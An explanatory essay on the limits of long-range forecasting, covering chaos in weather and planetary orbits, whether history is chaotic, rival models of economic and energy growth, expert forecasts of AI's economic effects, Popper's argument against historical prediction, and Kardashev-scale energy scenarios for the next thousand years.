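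The argument only works if small-scale motion carries enough of the energy. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes the theory as widely accepted but the model behind it as less so, mainly because the model's equations describe two-dimensional flow, while its best-known results assume an energy spectrum that fits those equations poorly. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that most of the initial uncertainty in simulations of two winter storms was at the largest scales. Forecasts of storms like these may fail because of ordinary errors in large features, well before cloud-scale errors have time to spread to larger scales.

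### Tests with machine-learning weather models

The best-known limit for weather forecasts is two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace this figure to a 1966 report that extrapolated from an early model in which errors doubled every five days. Later simulations with more detailed physics put the limit at around 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

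Vonich and Hakim then tried to exceed that limit using GraphCast, a machine-learning model trained on decades of past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they compared the model's forecast with the actual weather, adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The error ten days ahead fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts that they tuned over 32 days, the large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days and detectably resembled the real ones for 33.

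Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the tuning requires data on the weather being predicted. If the tuning fixed real mistakes in the record of the starting weather, the adjusted starting conditions should help any good model. In a test with another machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, they reduced the four-day error by 21%, against 62% in GraphCast. So some of the gain probably came from correcting real mistakes, and much of it from compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

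A more basic problem with using these models to test Lorenz's limit is that they seem to lack the process that causes it. In a physics-based model, a tiny disturbance grows explosively at small scales before it spreads to larger ones. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent machine-learning models and found that errors did spread to larger scales, but very small errors did not show this fast early growth.

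*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to coarse training data. The data leave out small, fast motions, so the models learn the average effect of those motions on the large-scale weather but not the errors they introduce. To test this, the team trained twelve networks of identical design on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on occasional snapshots of the slow variables forecast them well and showed no explosive error growth. Networks trained on everything behaved much more like the true system, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

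Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version that steps forward 1 hour at a time, tiny errors grew fast, much as they do in physics-based models, and forecasts were useful for 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues stop short of calling this the real butterfly effect, because even the 1-hour version was trained on coarse data that leave out the smallest motions and some variables.

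Vonich and Hakim interpret the evidence the opposite way. Their forecasts tracked the real atmosphere, with all its small-scale motion, and they think the easiest explanation is that small-scale errors only weakly affect the large patterns. That is possible, but a chaotic model responds strongly to slight changes in its starting conditions, so someone who has already seen the weather can steer the model towards it with a small adjustment. The result makes two weeks look less like a firm limit for the largest patterns, but it doesn't show that anyone could measure the atmosphere well enough to forecast them for a month. Lorenz's claim that there is some finite limit remains untested.

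### The Solar System

The planets' orbits are chaotic too, but astronomers can predict them well because their Lyapunov time is so long. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar averaged out the planets' yearly motion, leaving equations with 153,824 terms for the slow changes in their orbits, and ran them over 200 million years. He found that the inner planets have a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. A century is more than 8,000 Lyapunov times for the weather but only one fifty-thousandth of one for the inner planets, so over a century chaos enlarges an error in predicting their orbits by about 0.002%.

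Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, gives the example of a 15-metre error in the Earth's position today, which grows to 150 metres in 10 million years. After 100 million years it reaches 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the forecast can no longer be used to locate the Earth on its orbit. The error has grown by a factor of 10¹⁰, which takes 23 Lyapunov times. Knowing the Earth's position to 1.5 centimetres instead of 15 metres would extend the usable forecast by only about 30 million years.

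The example implies that the error grows tenfold every 10 million years, which gives a Lyapunov time of 4.3 million years. If the Lyapunov time were exactly 5 million years, the error after 100 million years would be about 7 million kilometres, some twenty times smaller. A Lyapunov time is the inverse of a growth rate, so the effect of an error in it compounds. The forecast horizon is much less sensitive, since at 5 million years the error would reach 150 million kilometres after 115 million years instead of 100 million.

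The Lyapunov time can be hard to determine even when the equations are known. The review *Chaos in the Solar System* reports that a second team, using a different method, also got about 5 million years for the whole solar system. But for the outer planets alone, the same team got 7 million years with one numerical method and 19 million with another.

Astronomers cannot calculate where Mercury will be in 3 billion years, but they can estimate how likely it is to still be orbiting the Sun. In 2008 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501 simulations of the next 5 billion years, all consistent with what astronomers know about the planets today. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that it could hit Venus or the Sun. In one of these, the disturbance spread to Mars and then to the other inner planets after about 3.4 billion years. When the pair ran 201 slight variations of that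 case, Mars hit the Earth in 29 and Venus hit the Earth in 18.

Which of these futures occurs depends on details far too small to measure. *Reduced solar quadrupole moment compensates for lack of asteroids* (2025) notes that shifting Mercury's starting position by a few centimetres can determine whether the system stays stable or ejects the planet. The 1% estimate has nevertheless held up well, and *Terminal instability of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss* (2026) still gives it as the standard figure.

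Estimates of the odds that Mercury's orbit will become unstable are sensitive to errors in the model. The long axis of Mercury's orbit turns by 5.58 arcseconds a year. In a model without general relativity, it turns by only 5.15, which is closer to Jupiter's 4.25, so the two orbits can more easily start turning at the same rate. Leaving out relativity changes Mercury's rate by only 8%, but it raises the share of simulations with collisions from 1% to 60%, according to Laskar. Most simulations also treat the Solar System as isolated. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, added passing stars and found that they raise the odds of Mercury's orbit becoming unstable by 50–80%.

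### When the statistics can still be forecast

Astronomers now rely on this distinction when they test their software. Individual planetary paths lose all resemblance to one another after about 100 million years, so there is no correct path to check a billion-year simulation against. *Mean-element Parareal* (2026) instead compares groups of runs. In 16 simulations of a billion years each with a new, faster method, Mercury's greatest eccentricity (how stretched its orbit is, from 0 for a circle to almost 1) averaged 0.316. The average with the old method was 0.324, and chance could easily explain the difference.

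Weather is the path the atmosphere takes, and climate is its statistics. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Stockholm on a given day next July, but July will be warmer than January. Lorenz distinguished two things people might want from a climate forecast. One is how the statistics will actually change, such as whether the next century will be colder than this one. The other, called a projection, is how they would differ under an altered condition, such as twice as much carbon dioxide.

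Chaos alone rules out neither. But statistics are only as predictable as whatever controls them. The seasons are easy to predict because the Earth's tilt and orbit hardly change from year to year. Slow parts of a system also help. If an ocean's surface is unusually warm and will stay warm for months, the odds for next season's weather shift in a way a forecaster can use, even though she can't predict individual storms. Ice sheets shift the odds over much longer periods. Lorenz pointed out that a forecaster who predicts that the next ice age won't begin within a hundred years is almost certain to be right.

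Long-range forecasts also depend on how many sets of long-run statistics a system can have. If there is only one, forecasters can estimate the odds from a long enough record. If there are two or more, chance early on may decide which one holds permanently. The difficult case is a system that keeps one set of statistics for a very long time and then switches to another. Lorenz called such a system "almost intransitive" and thought that the climate, with its ice ages and warm periods, might be an example. People living between two switches would collect centuries of consistent data without seeing any sign that the odds could change.

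Lorenz concluded from this that when a system stays in one condition for longer, its near future is easier to forecast, but a record of that condition is a poorer guide to its long-run behaviour. The century of growth data behind most income forecasts could be a poor guide to long-run growth for the same reason.

### Is human history chaotic?

People often say that small changes can greatly alter a society's future. Philip Tetlock, who spent decades scoring the predictions of political experts, found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, and he blamed "the butterfly dynamics of nonlinear systems." Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, says more cautiously that if societies are this sensitive in the respects that matter, it may be impossible to influence the far future predictably. He also notes that Tetlock's experts were still doing significantly better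 than chance.

Declining accuracy is weak evidence of chaos in any case. Random shocks would produce it, and so would experts with bad theories.

Many small accidents have had large consequences. In November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall earlier than planned, because fog was expected to ground his plane and he had to catch a train. Thirteen minutes later a bomb went off behind where he had been speaking. In August 1945 an American bomber carrying an atomic bomb found its target, Kokura, hidden by cloud and smoke, and bombed Nagasaki instead.

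Both of these depended on the weather, which is chaotic and affects people's lives in many small ways. Nobody in June 1945 could have forecast the sky over Kokura on 9 August. So some events in history are unpredictable more than a few weeks ahead, even if nothing in society itself makes small differences grow. Who is born is similarly unpredictable, since a slight change in the timing of a conception means a different child. Within a few generations, a small disturbance could lead to a world with largely different people in it.

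It is much less clear whether that world would differ in its broad features, because many forces push different histories toward similar outcomes. One is competition. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, so an accident to either man would probably not have delayed it for long. Countries and companies that ignore a useful enough invention also tend to lose ground to those that adopt it, whoever invented it. Populations also recover. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but the population returned to its earlier level over the next two centuries or so. Geography keeps drawing people to the same harbours and river valleys. Hiroshima, for example, had regained its pre-war population by the end of the 1950s.

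These forces damp some differences but not others. Europe's population recovered from the plague, but wages, land ownership and the position of peasants had changed by then, and in some regions the changes were permanent. A forecaster might therefore predict the population of a coast reasonably well but do very badly at predicting which state governs it.

History can also be sensitive to accidents without being chaotic. A ball balanced on a ridge may roll into either valley at the slightest touch, but once it is well down one side, further touches make no difference. Some historical turning points look like this. A close battle or a contested succession might go either way, and afterwards institutions make the result hard to reverse. In a chaotic system, small differences would keep growing all the time, even in quiet years. A forecaster who knows how a turning point was resolved can forecast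 far ahead, but in a chaotic system she has to keep taking new measurements and can only ever forecast a short way ahead.

History fits the definition of chaos badly. The definition requires fixed rules, but people invent new technologies, laws and ways of fighting that change how later events unfold. It also requires bounded quantities, and not all historical quantities are bounded. World income has grown enormously over two centuries and nobody knows its upper limit, though shares of world population or territory always stay between 0 and 100%.

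Nobody appears to have measured a Lyapunov time for history, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Lorenz named two ways to measure how fast errors grow. The first is to run a good model twice from nearly identical starting points. Astronomers can do this because they have the equations for gravity. There are no comparable equations for societies, and a Lyapunov time from an invented model would describe only that model. The second is to wait until the real system returns almost exactly to an earlier state, then measure how quickly its new path diverges from the old one. Lorenz thought the wait might be very long even for the atmosphere. For human history this method looks hopeless, because the world will not return to its state in, say, 1925, and nobody has detailed enough records to recognise the match if it did.

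Even a rough estimate of the Lyapunov time would help a great deal. A disturbance of one part in a billion would reach full size in about 200 years if the Lyapunov time were ten years, and in about 2,000 if it were a hundred. With the shorter time, today's smallest accidents would reshape everything about the year 3000 that competition, demography and geography don't determine. With the longer time, large facts that historians could in principle observe now might already have settled much of what the world will be like in that year.

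## When the model itself may be wrong

A forecaster can measure a growth rate precisely and still go wrong because growth doesn't follow the curve she chose. *Structural uncertainty* is doubt about which model or mechanism is right, rather than about the numbers within a model. It is easy to overlook because curves that fit the past equally well may not diverge until long after the forecast is made.

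### Four curves through the same data

World energy use rose from about 5 terawatts (trillion watts, or TW) in 1965 to 20 in 2024. Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the 60 annual figures. The line rises by 0.244 TW a year and the exponential by 2.01% a year. Each accounts for 98.7% of the variation, and in a more formal comparison the difference between them was well within the margin of error.

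A *logistic* curve also fits. It starts out almost exponential and levels off as it nears a ceiling:

growth rate = r × (1 − P / K)

Here P is the current level and K is the ceiling. While P is far below K, the growth rate is close to r, so early data contain little information about the ceiling. From 1965 to 2024, a logistic curve can stay within 3% of the 2.01% exponential if the ceiling is 100 TW, and within 0.3% if it is 1,000 TW. Gurovich puts the errors in the energy figures at 5–10% before 1980 and 1–2% after 2000.

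| Energy use, starting from 20 TW in 2024 | After 50 years | After 200 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 32 TW | 69 TW | 264 TW |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100 TW | 44 TW | 96 TW | 100 TW |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 TW | 54 TW | 550 TW | 1,000 TW |
| Exponential | 55 TW | 1,100 TW | 11 billion TW |

The highest figure is 1.7 times the lowest after 50 years, 16 times after 200 and about 100 million times after 1,000.

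Gurovich concludes that Kardashev's assumption of 1% growth a year is wrong, and the data support him, since energy use has grown about twice as fast. He also describes energy growth as slower than exponential. That conclusion depends on separate arguments about physical limits, because a straight line and an exponential fit the data equally well.

Growth can also be faster than exponential, with the growth rate itself rising. Such a curve would fit these energy figures poorly, because their growth has not sped up since 1965, but it fits world output over the past 12,000 years well. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman extends a curve of this kind from the 2019 level of $74 trillion (in 1990 dollars) to $500 trillion in 2037. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) fits a different curve to recent World Bank data and finds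 growth settling near 2.5% a year, which would give about $115 trillion in 2037. The two forecasts can't be compared at 50, 200 or 1,000 years, because Roodman's curve reaches infinity in 2047.

### Rival accounts of long-run growth

The standard account of long-run economic growth is that income per person grows exponentially at a steady rate. The best evidence for this comes from the richest countries, such as the United States, where income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. The theory behind it is weaker. Growth is steady in Robert Solow's 1950s model because he assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate. Later theories try to explain where technology comes from, but Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, points out that they typically produce steady growth only if the spillovers from one person's investment to everyone else have exactly the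 right strength.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, lets the growth rate depend on the size of the economy, y:

growth rate = s × y^B

If B is zero, growth is exponential. His preferred estimate, from data since 10,000 BCE, is 0.55, so doubling the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. Each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, just as the shrinking delays in Lorenz's 1969 argument about the weather add up to ten days.

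Growth can accelerate because any number of people can use an idea at once. Doubling the workers and machines in an economy roughly doubles its output, and doubling the level of technology as well quadruples it. If people reinvest part of that output in workers, machines and research, the next round of growth is faster.

When Roodman added random shocks to the equation, output reached infinity by 2047 in half the simulated futures, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He takes this as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and could lead to a boom or a collapse, but he doesn't expect infinite output. In one version of the model, growth used up natural resources, and explosive growth turned into a crash.

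The record of such forecasts is poor. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half. Roodman tested his own model by fitting it to the data up to each date and forecasting the next figure. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near the top of the forecast range, and output since 1990 was low relative to the forecasts. The model therefore doesn't capture how suddenly growth rose in the industrial revolution or how steady it has been recently.

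Another economist, Robin Hanson, explains both with a series of separate growth modes. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes two million years of world output as a combination of three exponentials, beginning with hunting. In the simplest version, they add up:

output = a₁e^(r₁t) + a₂e^(r₂t) + a₃e^(r₃t)

A new growth mode starts small and grows faster than the old one. A mode that starts at 0.1% of the economy and grows 10 percentage points a year faster than the rest would be as large as the rest after about 70 years. For the first 20 years, though, it would stay below 1% of the total, and a forecaster would probably miss it. Growth looks steady within a mode and accelerates from one mode to the next. Hanson used this pattern to project a fourth mode in which, Roodman reports, the economy would double in a matter of days. Three modes give only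 two transitions, which is very little evidence about when a third would come or how fast the economy would then grow.

The economist Charles Jones argues that growth depends on the number of people looking for ideas. Suppose that

growth rate of technology = c × R / A^β

where R is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Growth stays constant only if R keeps pace with A^β. The growth rate of technology is then n/β, where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. If that number stops growing, technology still advances but ever more slowly in percentage terms. When β is 1, it rises by the same amount each year, in a straight line.

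Some evidence suggests that productivity already behaves this way. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that across countries it rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compared the two models statistically and found that the data favoured constant amounts even when that model was given a low initial probability. But the yearly amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Three changes in under four centuries would mean about eight in a millennium, and the straight-line model cannot forecast their dates or sizes.

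Charles Jones's account is also hard to reconcile with US history, since population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet growth in income per person hardly changed. A defender can reply that a rising share of people went into research, which could have made up for slower population growth, but that share can't rise forever.

One mechanism could explain both accelerating growth in the past and a slowdown in the future. For most of history, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that this loop can produce faster-than-exponential growth even if ideas keep getting harder to find. Then, as people became richer, they began having fewer children. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this change explains why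 growth in the richest countries has been roughly constant for 150 years after accelerating for 10,000. If so, long-run growth depends heavily on whether higher output will again increase the number of researchers.

### What experts expect from AI

AI could restore the loop if it can do research, because higher output would then pay for more AI systems to do that research. In some theoretical models, growth then becomes faster than exponential. The economist Daron Acemoglu is more sceptical, and estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term.

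Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed people about this between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only a small share of the 4,866 experts invited took part, but reweighting the economists to match those invited made little difference to the results.

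Participants gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and in the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Participants then forecast US growth four times, once based on everything they believed and once assuming each scenario.

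Without assuming a particular rate of progress, the median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. If they assumed rapid progress, the median forecast rose to 3.3% for the first period and 3.5% for the second. Other groups expected rapid progress to have a larger effect.

| Forecast US growth in 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid | Median | 10th to 90th percentile |
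|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists' written reasons included slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and political conflict. No group's median came near the 30% a year that Davidson uses to define explosive growth.

The team also split the spread in the economists' forecasts into four parts. For growth in 2025–2029, 79% of the spread came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given AI scenario, and 5% from each one's uncertainty about which scenario would occur. Disagreement between economists about growth within the same scenario accounted for 16%, and disagreement about the scenarios for 0.3%. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and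 much less about how fast AI will improve.

That conclusion seems right for these economists, but the method exaggerates the contrast. The calculation merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement over which of the two was more likely counted as disagreement about economic effects. The economists also thought that rapid progress was unlikely and would add only about one percentage point to growth, so the choice of scenario could not account for much of the spread. When the team pooled the forecasts, it capped growth at 10% a year, which excluded the range where the rival theories differ most. The team also suggests that participants may have stayed too close to the historical data shown in the survey.

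### Popper's argument against predicting history

The effects of AI depend partly on discoveries that nobody has made yet. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that this makes it impossible to predict the course of history. He was attacking Marxism and other theories that claim to have found laws of historical development. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* sets out the argument in three steps:

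1. The growth of knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would dispute the first premise. Popper supports the second by pointing out that anyone who could predict a future discovery in full would already have made it.

Mises Wire replies that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know and we don't, then we can't know any of it now, but the definition doesn't show that there will be any such knowledge. Similarly, students can't answer exam questions they don't know the answers to, but that doesn't show that the exam contains any. This is a good objection to the claim that logic alone rules out prediction. It doesn't help forecasters much in practice, because past discoveries have often surprised everyone,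 and Mises Wire expects future ones to do the same.

Popper also gave a stronger version, that no predictor, human or machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them. Even this version applies only to the content of a discovery. For example, at the start of the twentieth century some people correctly predicted television without knowing how to build it.

The conclusion is also broader than the premises allow. Knowledge influences history, but some facts about the future may hold regardless of what people discover. Sandberg (2021) argues in *Popper vs macrohistory* that Popper's critique goes too far, and separates the kinds of prediction that look possible from those that don't. The essay *Predictions* similarly rejects any attempt to calculate a society's total future state from its present state and a set of laws, but accepts short extensions of stable trends and probability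 ranges for limited outcomes. Popper himself allowed predictions of what would happen under stated conditions, which are projections in the sense used here.

His argument affects some accounts of growth more than others. Charles Jones's equation requires the number of researchers and their average productivity, but not what they will find. A forecast of Hanson's next growth mode depends on when someone will invent whatever starts it, which is hard to predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two large surveys of experts taken a year apart. The median date moved from 2060 to 2047 for AI that outperforms people at every task, and from 2164 to 2116 for the full automation of labour.

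### Why one model's interval is too narrow

A prediction interval computed within one model depends on that model being right. Gurovich gives a 95% interval of 1.94% to 2.08% for the growth rate of energy use, which implies 5 billion to 22 billion TW after 1,000 years. The straight line fits the same data equally well but gives 264 TW, about 20 million times less than the bottom of that range. Even if growth is exponential, the interval is too narrow because Gurovich treated each year's error as independent. Fast and slow years come in runs, so 60 annual figures contain less information than 60 independent ones would.

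The 16-year margin around Roodman's date of 2047 also leaves out uncertainty about the model's structure, as Roodman notes. Using different parts of the output data moves the date to 2041 or 2060. Applying the same equation to population moves it to 2175. For income per person, the equation works so badly that the median simulated history explodes by 6600 BCE.

One remedy is to average over several models. The forecaster gives each model a probability and combines their forecasts in those proportions. The spread of the combined forecast then has two parts:

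total variance = average variance within the models + variance between their central forecasts

An interval from a single model includes only the first part. If the exponential and the straight line each get a probability of one half, the second part makes up over 99.9% of the variance in the logarithm of energy use after 1,000 years.

Averaging across the models on the list makes the interval wide enough to cover them. It can also give more weight to the model that the data favour, as in the comparison by Jones and colleagues. But when two models fit equally well, the data barely change their weights, which therefore still depend on the forecaster's judgement.

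The average can be a poor summary. With equal weights, mean energy use after 1,000 years is about 5 billion TW, which neither model predicts. If Roodman's curve is given a probability of even one in a million, mean world output in 2074 is infinite. Averaging can also make a forecast too cautious. Karger and colleagues cite a proof that when several forecasters are each well calibrated, mixing their forecasts this way gives a result that is not well calibrated.

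Averaging over models also can't account for one that nobody has thought of. A forecaster in 1700 could have averaged over every growth curve people could then imagine and still left out the industrial revolution. She could have reserved some probability for "none of these" and widened her interval, much as the demographers advising Rennert and colleagues asked for a wider range of birth rates. But she could not have worked out from the data how much to reserve.

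Evidence from outside the data can sometimes rule out a model. As long as people stay on Earth, physical limits would stop exponential growth in energy use well before the year 3000. Removing the exponential model leaves three of the four 1,000-year forecasts and reduces the ratio of the highest to the lowest from 100 million to ten.

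## Energy use over a thousand years and more

In 1964 Nikolai Kardashev wanted to know how powerful a radio signal from another civilisation could be. That depends on how much energy an old civilisation uses, which he estimated by extending humanity's energy use into the future.

Kardashev put humanity's energy use at 4 × 10¹⁹ ergs a second (4 TW) and the Sun's output at 4 × 10³³ ergs a second, which is 10¹⁴ times as much. At a steady growth rate of r a year, energy use rises by that factor in ln(10¹⁴) / r = 32.2 / r years, or about 3,200 years if r is 1%. Matching the output of 10¹¹ stars like the Sun, roughly a galaxy, requires a 10²⁵-fold rise, which takes 57.6 / r years, or about 5,800 years at the same rate. In a passage that Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu quote in *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), he admitted that these figures seemed "inordinately high", but he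 saw no reason for growth to slow down much.

| Growth a year | Years to match the Sun | Years to match 10¹¹ stars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6,400 | 11,500 |
| 1% | 3,200 | 5,800 |
| 2% | 1,600 | 2,900 |

Halving the growth rate doubles the time needed to reach a given level of energy use. An error in the starting level matters much less. If Kardashev had been wrong about energy use in 1964 by a factor of ten, his first date would have moved by only 230 years.

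How much energy humanity will use at a given date is far harder to forecast than when its use will reach a given level. If energy use grew by 0.5% a year for 3,200 years, humanity would use a ten-millionth of the Sun's output. At 2% a year, it would use the output of 10¹⁴ Suns, or a thousand galaxies.

Kardashev used the same reasoning to sort civilisations into three types. Type I uses about as much energy as humanity did in 1964, Type II uses the output of its star, and Type III uses the output of its galaxy. Later astronomers moved Type I up to 10¹⁶ watts, as a round figure for the energy available on a planet, and made the scale continuous:

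K = log₁₀(power in watts / 10⁶) / 10

Each whole step on this scale is a factor of ten billion. Humanity, at 20 TW, is at about 0.73.

### Energy use since 1964

If energy use had grown by 1% a year from Kardashev's 4 TW, it would have reached 7.3 TW in 2024, but it reached about 20 TW. At the 2.01% growth that Gurovich fitted to the data, humanity's energy use would match the Sun's output around the year 3550, some 1,600 years sooner than Kardashev calculated. If energy use instead followed the straight line that fits the same data equally well, matching the Sun's output would take 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe.

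Even the past growth rate depends on how one measures it. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives an average of 2.14% a year from 1964 to 2024. The first and last values in Gurovich's series imply a higher rate, 2.4%, because growth was fastest in the early years and the fitted curve smooths that out. The choice hardly matters over sixty years, but after a thousand years, energy use would be about 40 times as high with 2.4% growth as with 2.01%.

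The period from which a forecaster takes the growth rate matters even more. In 1975 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner took a rate of 7% a year from the available data. At that rate, energy use would reach the Sun's output in under 500 years. Growth has slowed a great deal since. World energy supply rose by 1.7% in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026).

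Energy use has also grown more slowly than the economy. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* reports that energy use has risen sixfold and the world economy fourteenfold since the Energy Institute's annual review first appeared some 75 years ago. A forecaster who is confident about economic growth must therefore also estimate how much energy each dollar of output will require.

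### Ten scenarios for a thousand years ahead

Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu study technosignatures, which are signs of technology that a telescope might detect on other planets. They wanted a wider range of examples than one growth curve can give, so they asked which kinds of economy, government, society and technology could exist together on and around Earth in a thousand years.

They started with three features of society. In the economy, most resources are either scarce, as they are now, or practically unlimited. Politics has four categories:

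- Rule by one: a single actor holds all global political power.
- Rule by few: a small number of actors hold most of it, which is closest to the present.
- Rule by all: power is widely spread.
- Rule by none: global political order is absent or has broken down.

Society is either hierarchical or distributed, where "distributed" means that people deal with each other mainly as equals. These options give 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations.

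The team described technology by five features: how far it overlaps with the living world, how many centres it has in space, whether anyone plans it centrally, how independently machines act, and how small its smallest connected parts are. These features give 360 combinations, and pairing every society with every technology gives 5,760.

To remove inconsistent combinations, the team scored each pair of options from 0 (inconsistent) to 3 (highly consistent). For example, they rejected the pairing of rule by one with a distributed society. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote arguments for and against each pair, and the team checked these, corrected some errors and made the decisions themselves.

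Only 3 of the 16 societies remained. Two combine scarcity and hierarchy with rule by one or by a few, and the third combines abundance and a distributed society with rule by all. Every combination with rule by none was eliminated. For technology, the team kept only pairs with the top score, which left 11 of 360 combinations.

That left 33 pairings of a society with a technology. The team kept the 16 in which they judged that the culture behind the society fitted the culture behind the technology. They then merged the most similar technologies, which left ten scenarios.

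This method reveals assumptions that a growth curve hides, but its results depend heavily on the team's judgement. For example, it excluded a world of abundance run by a few people, though such a world seems possible. A lower threshold for technology might have kept more of the 360 combinations.

The team then filled in each scenario by deciding how many people live on each planet or moon, how they get food and protection, and how they use the land. In all ten scenarios, humans have survived as a single species and no aliens have interfered. The team acknowledges that other people starting from the same combinations might describe different worlds.

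| Scenario | Rule by | The world in a thousand years | Energy use (joules a year) | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | few | Subsistence living with simple tools | 3 × 10¹⁹ | stable |
| Restoration | all | Local technology repairs nature after a collapse | 3 × 10²⁰ | stable |
| Golden Age | all | Abundance, with small settlements beyond Earth | 8 × 10²⁰ | stable |
| Big Brother is Watching | one | An autocrat rations resources on an urbanised Earth | 2 × 10²¹ | 0.12% |
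| Ouroboros | few | Oligarchs rule through repeated collapses | 2 × 10²¹ | oscillating |
| Out of Eden | all | Earth returns to nature and technology moves to space | 2 × 10²¹ | stable |
| Transhumanism | all | People redesign life on Earth and settle Mars | 3 × 10²¹ | stable |
| Wild West | few | Competition for scarce resources, cities on the Moon and Mars | 8 × 10²¹ | 0.26% |
| Sword of Damocles | few | Fragile technology controls most of nature | 2 × 10²² | 0.35% |
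| Deus Ex Machina | all | Conscious AI leaves Earth and builds across the solar system | 10²⁵ | 0.98% |

Humanity now uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, so the scenarios range from a twentieth of today's energy use to about 17,000 times as much. The highest scenario is over 300,000 times the lowest, and their average growth rates are 0.98% and −0.3% a year.

In the two highest scenarios, energy use grows by 0.35% a year (Sword of Damocles) and 0.98% a year (Deus Ex Machina). Over a thousand years, this small difference of 0.63 percentage points compounds to a factor of e^6.3, or about 540. The rounded energy figures in the table differ by a factor of 500.

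Knowing how a world is governed would not narrow the range of its possible energy use much. Energy use varies nearly 700-fold among the scenarios with rule by few and more than 30,000-fold among those with rule by all.

### What the energy figures depend on

The team calculated every energy figure by multiplying the scenario's population by 75 billion joules (75 GJ) per person per year. That is enough for a high quality of life today and is close to the current world average. The team reasoned that future technology might need more energy per person but also use it more efficiently, and that these effects might cancel out.

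Energy use per person might stay constant, but it hasn't so far. Dividing Gurovich's energy series by world population gives about 47 GJ per person in 1965 and 78 GJ in 2024, a rise of about 0.9% a year. If use per person kept rising by even 0.5% a year, every figure in the table would be about 150 times higher. The energy range reflects only differences in population, and a full range would also have to allow for changes in energy use per person.

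The assumption fits the Deus Ex Machina scenario worst. Its 200 trillion inhabitants are presumably almost all artificial, and there is no obvious reason why an AI would need as much energy as a person. The team also describes the AIs as building enough of a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors around the Sun, to capture a large fraction of the Sun's output. But the scenario's energy figure, 10²⁵ joules a year, is less than a billionth of that output, so it is far too low if the description is right.

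The figure for Ouroboros is the world's energy use shortly before a collapse. A thousand years from now, this world is partway through its third period of growth and uses less energy than we do today, so it belongs near the bottom of the table when the scenarios are compared at that date.

The scenarios also have no probabilities attached. Five of the ten have stable energy use, but this doesn't mean energy use has a 50% chance of becoming stable. The team gives a similar warning about the nine scenarios in which radio signals leak into space. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere: Strategies for Observing Technosignatures*, used the scenarios to test which future telescopes could detect each kind of civilisation. A varied set of cases is enough for that test, but a forecast of energy use would also need probabilities.

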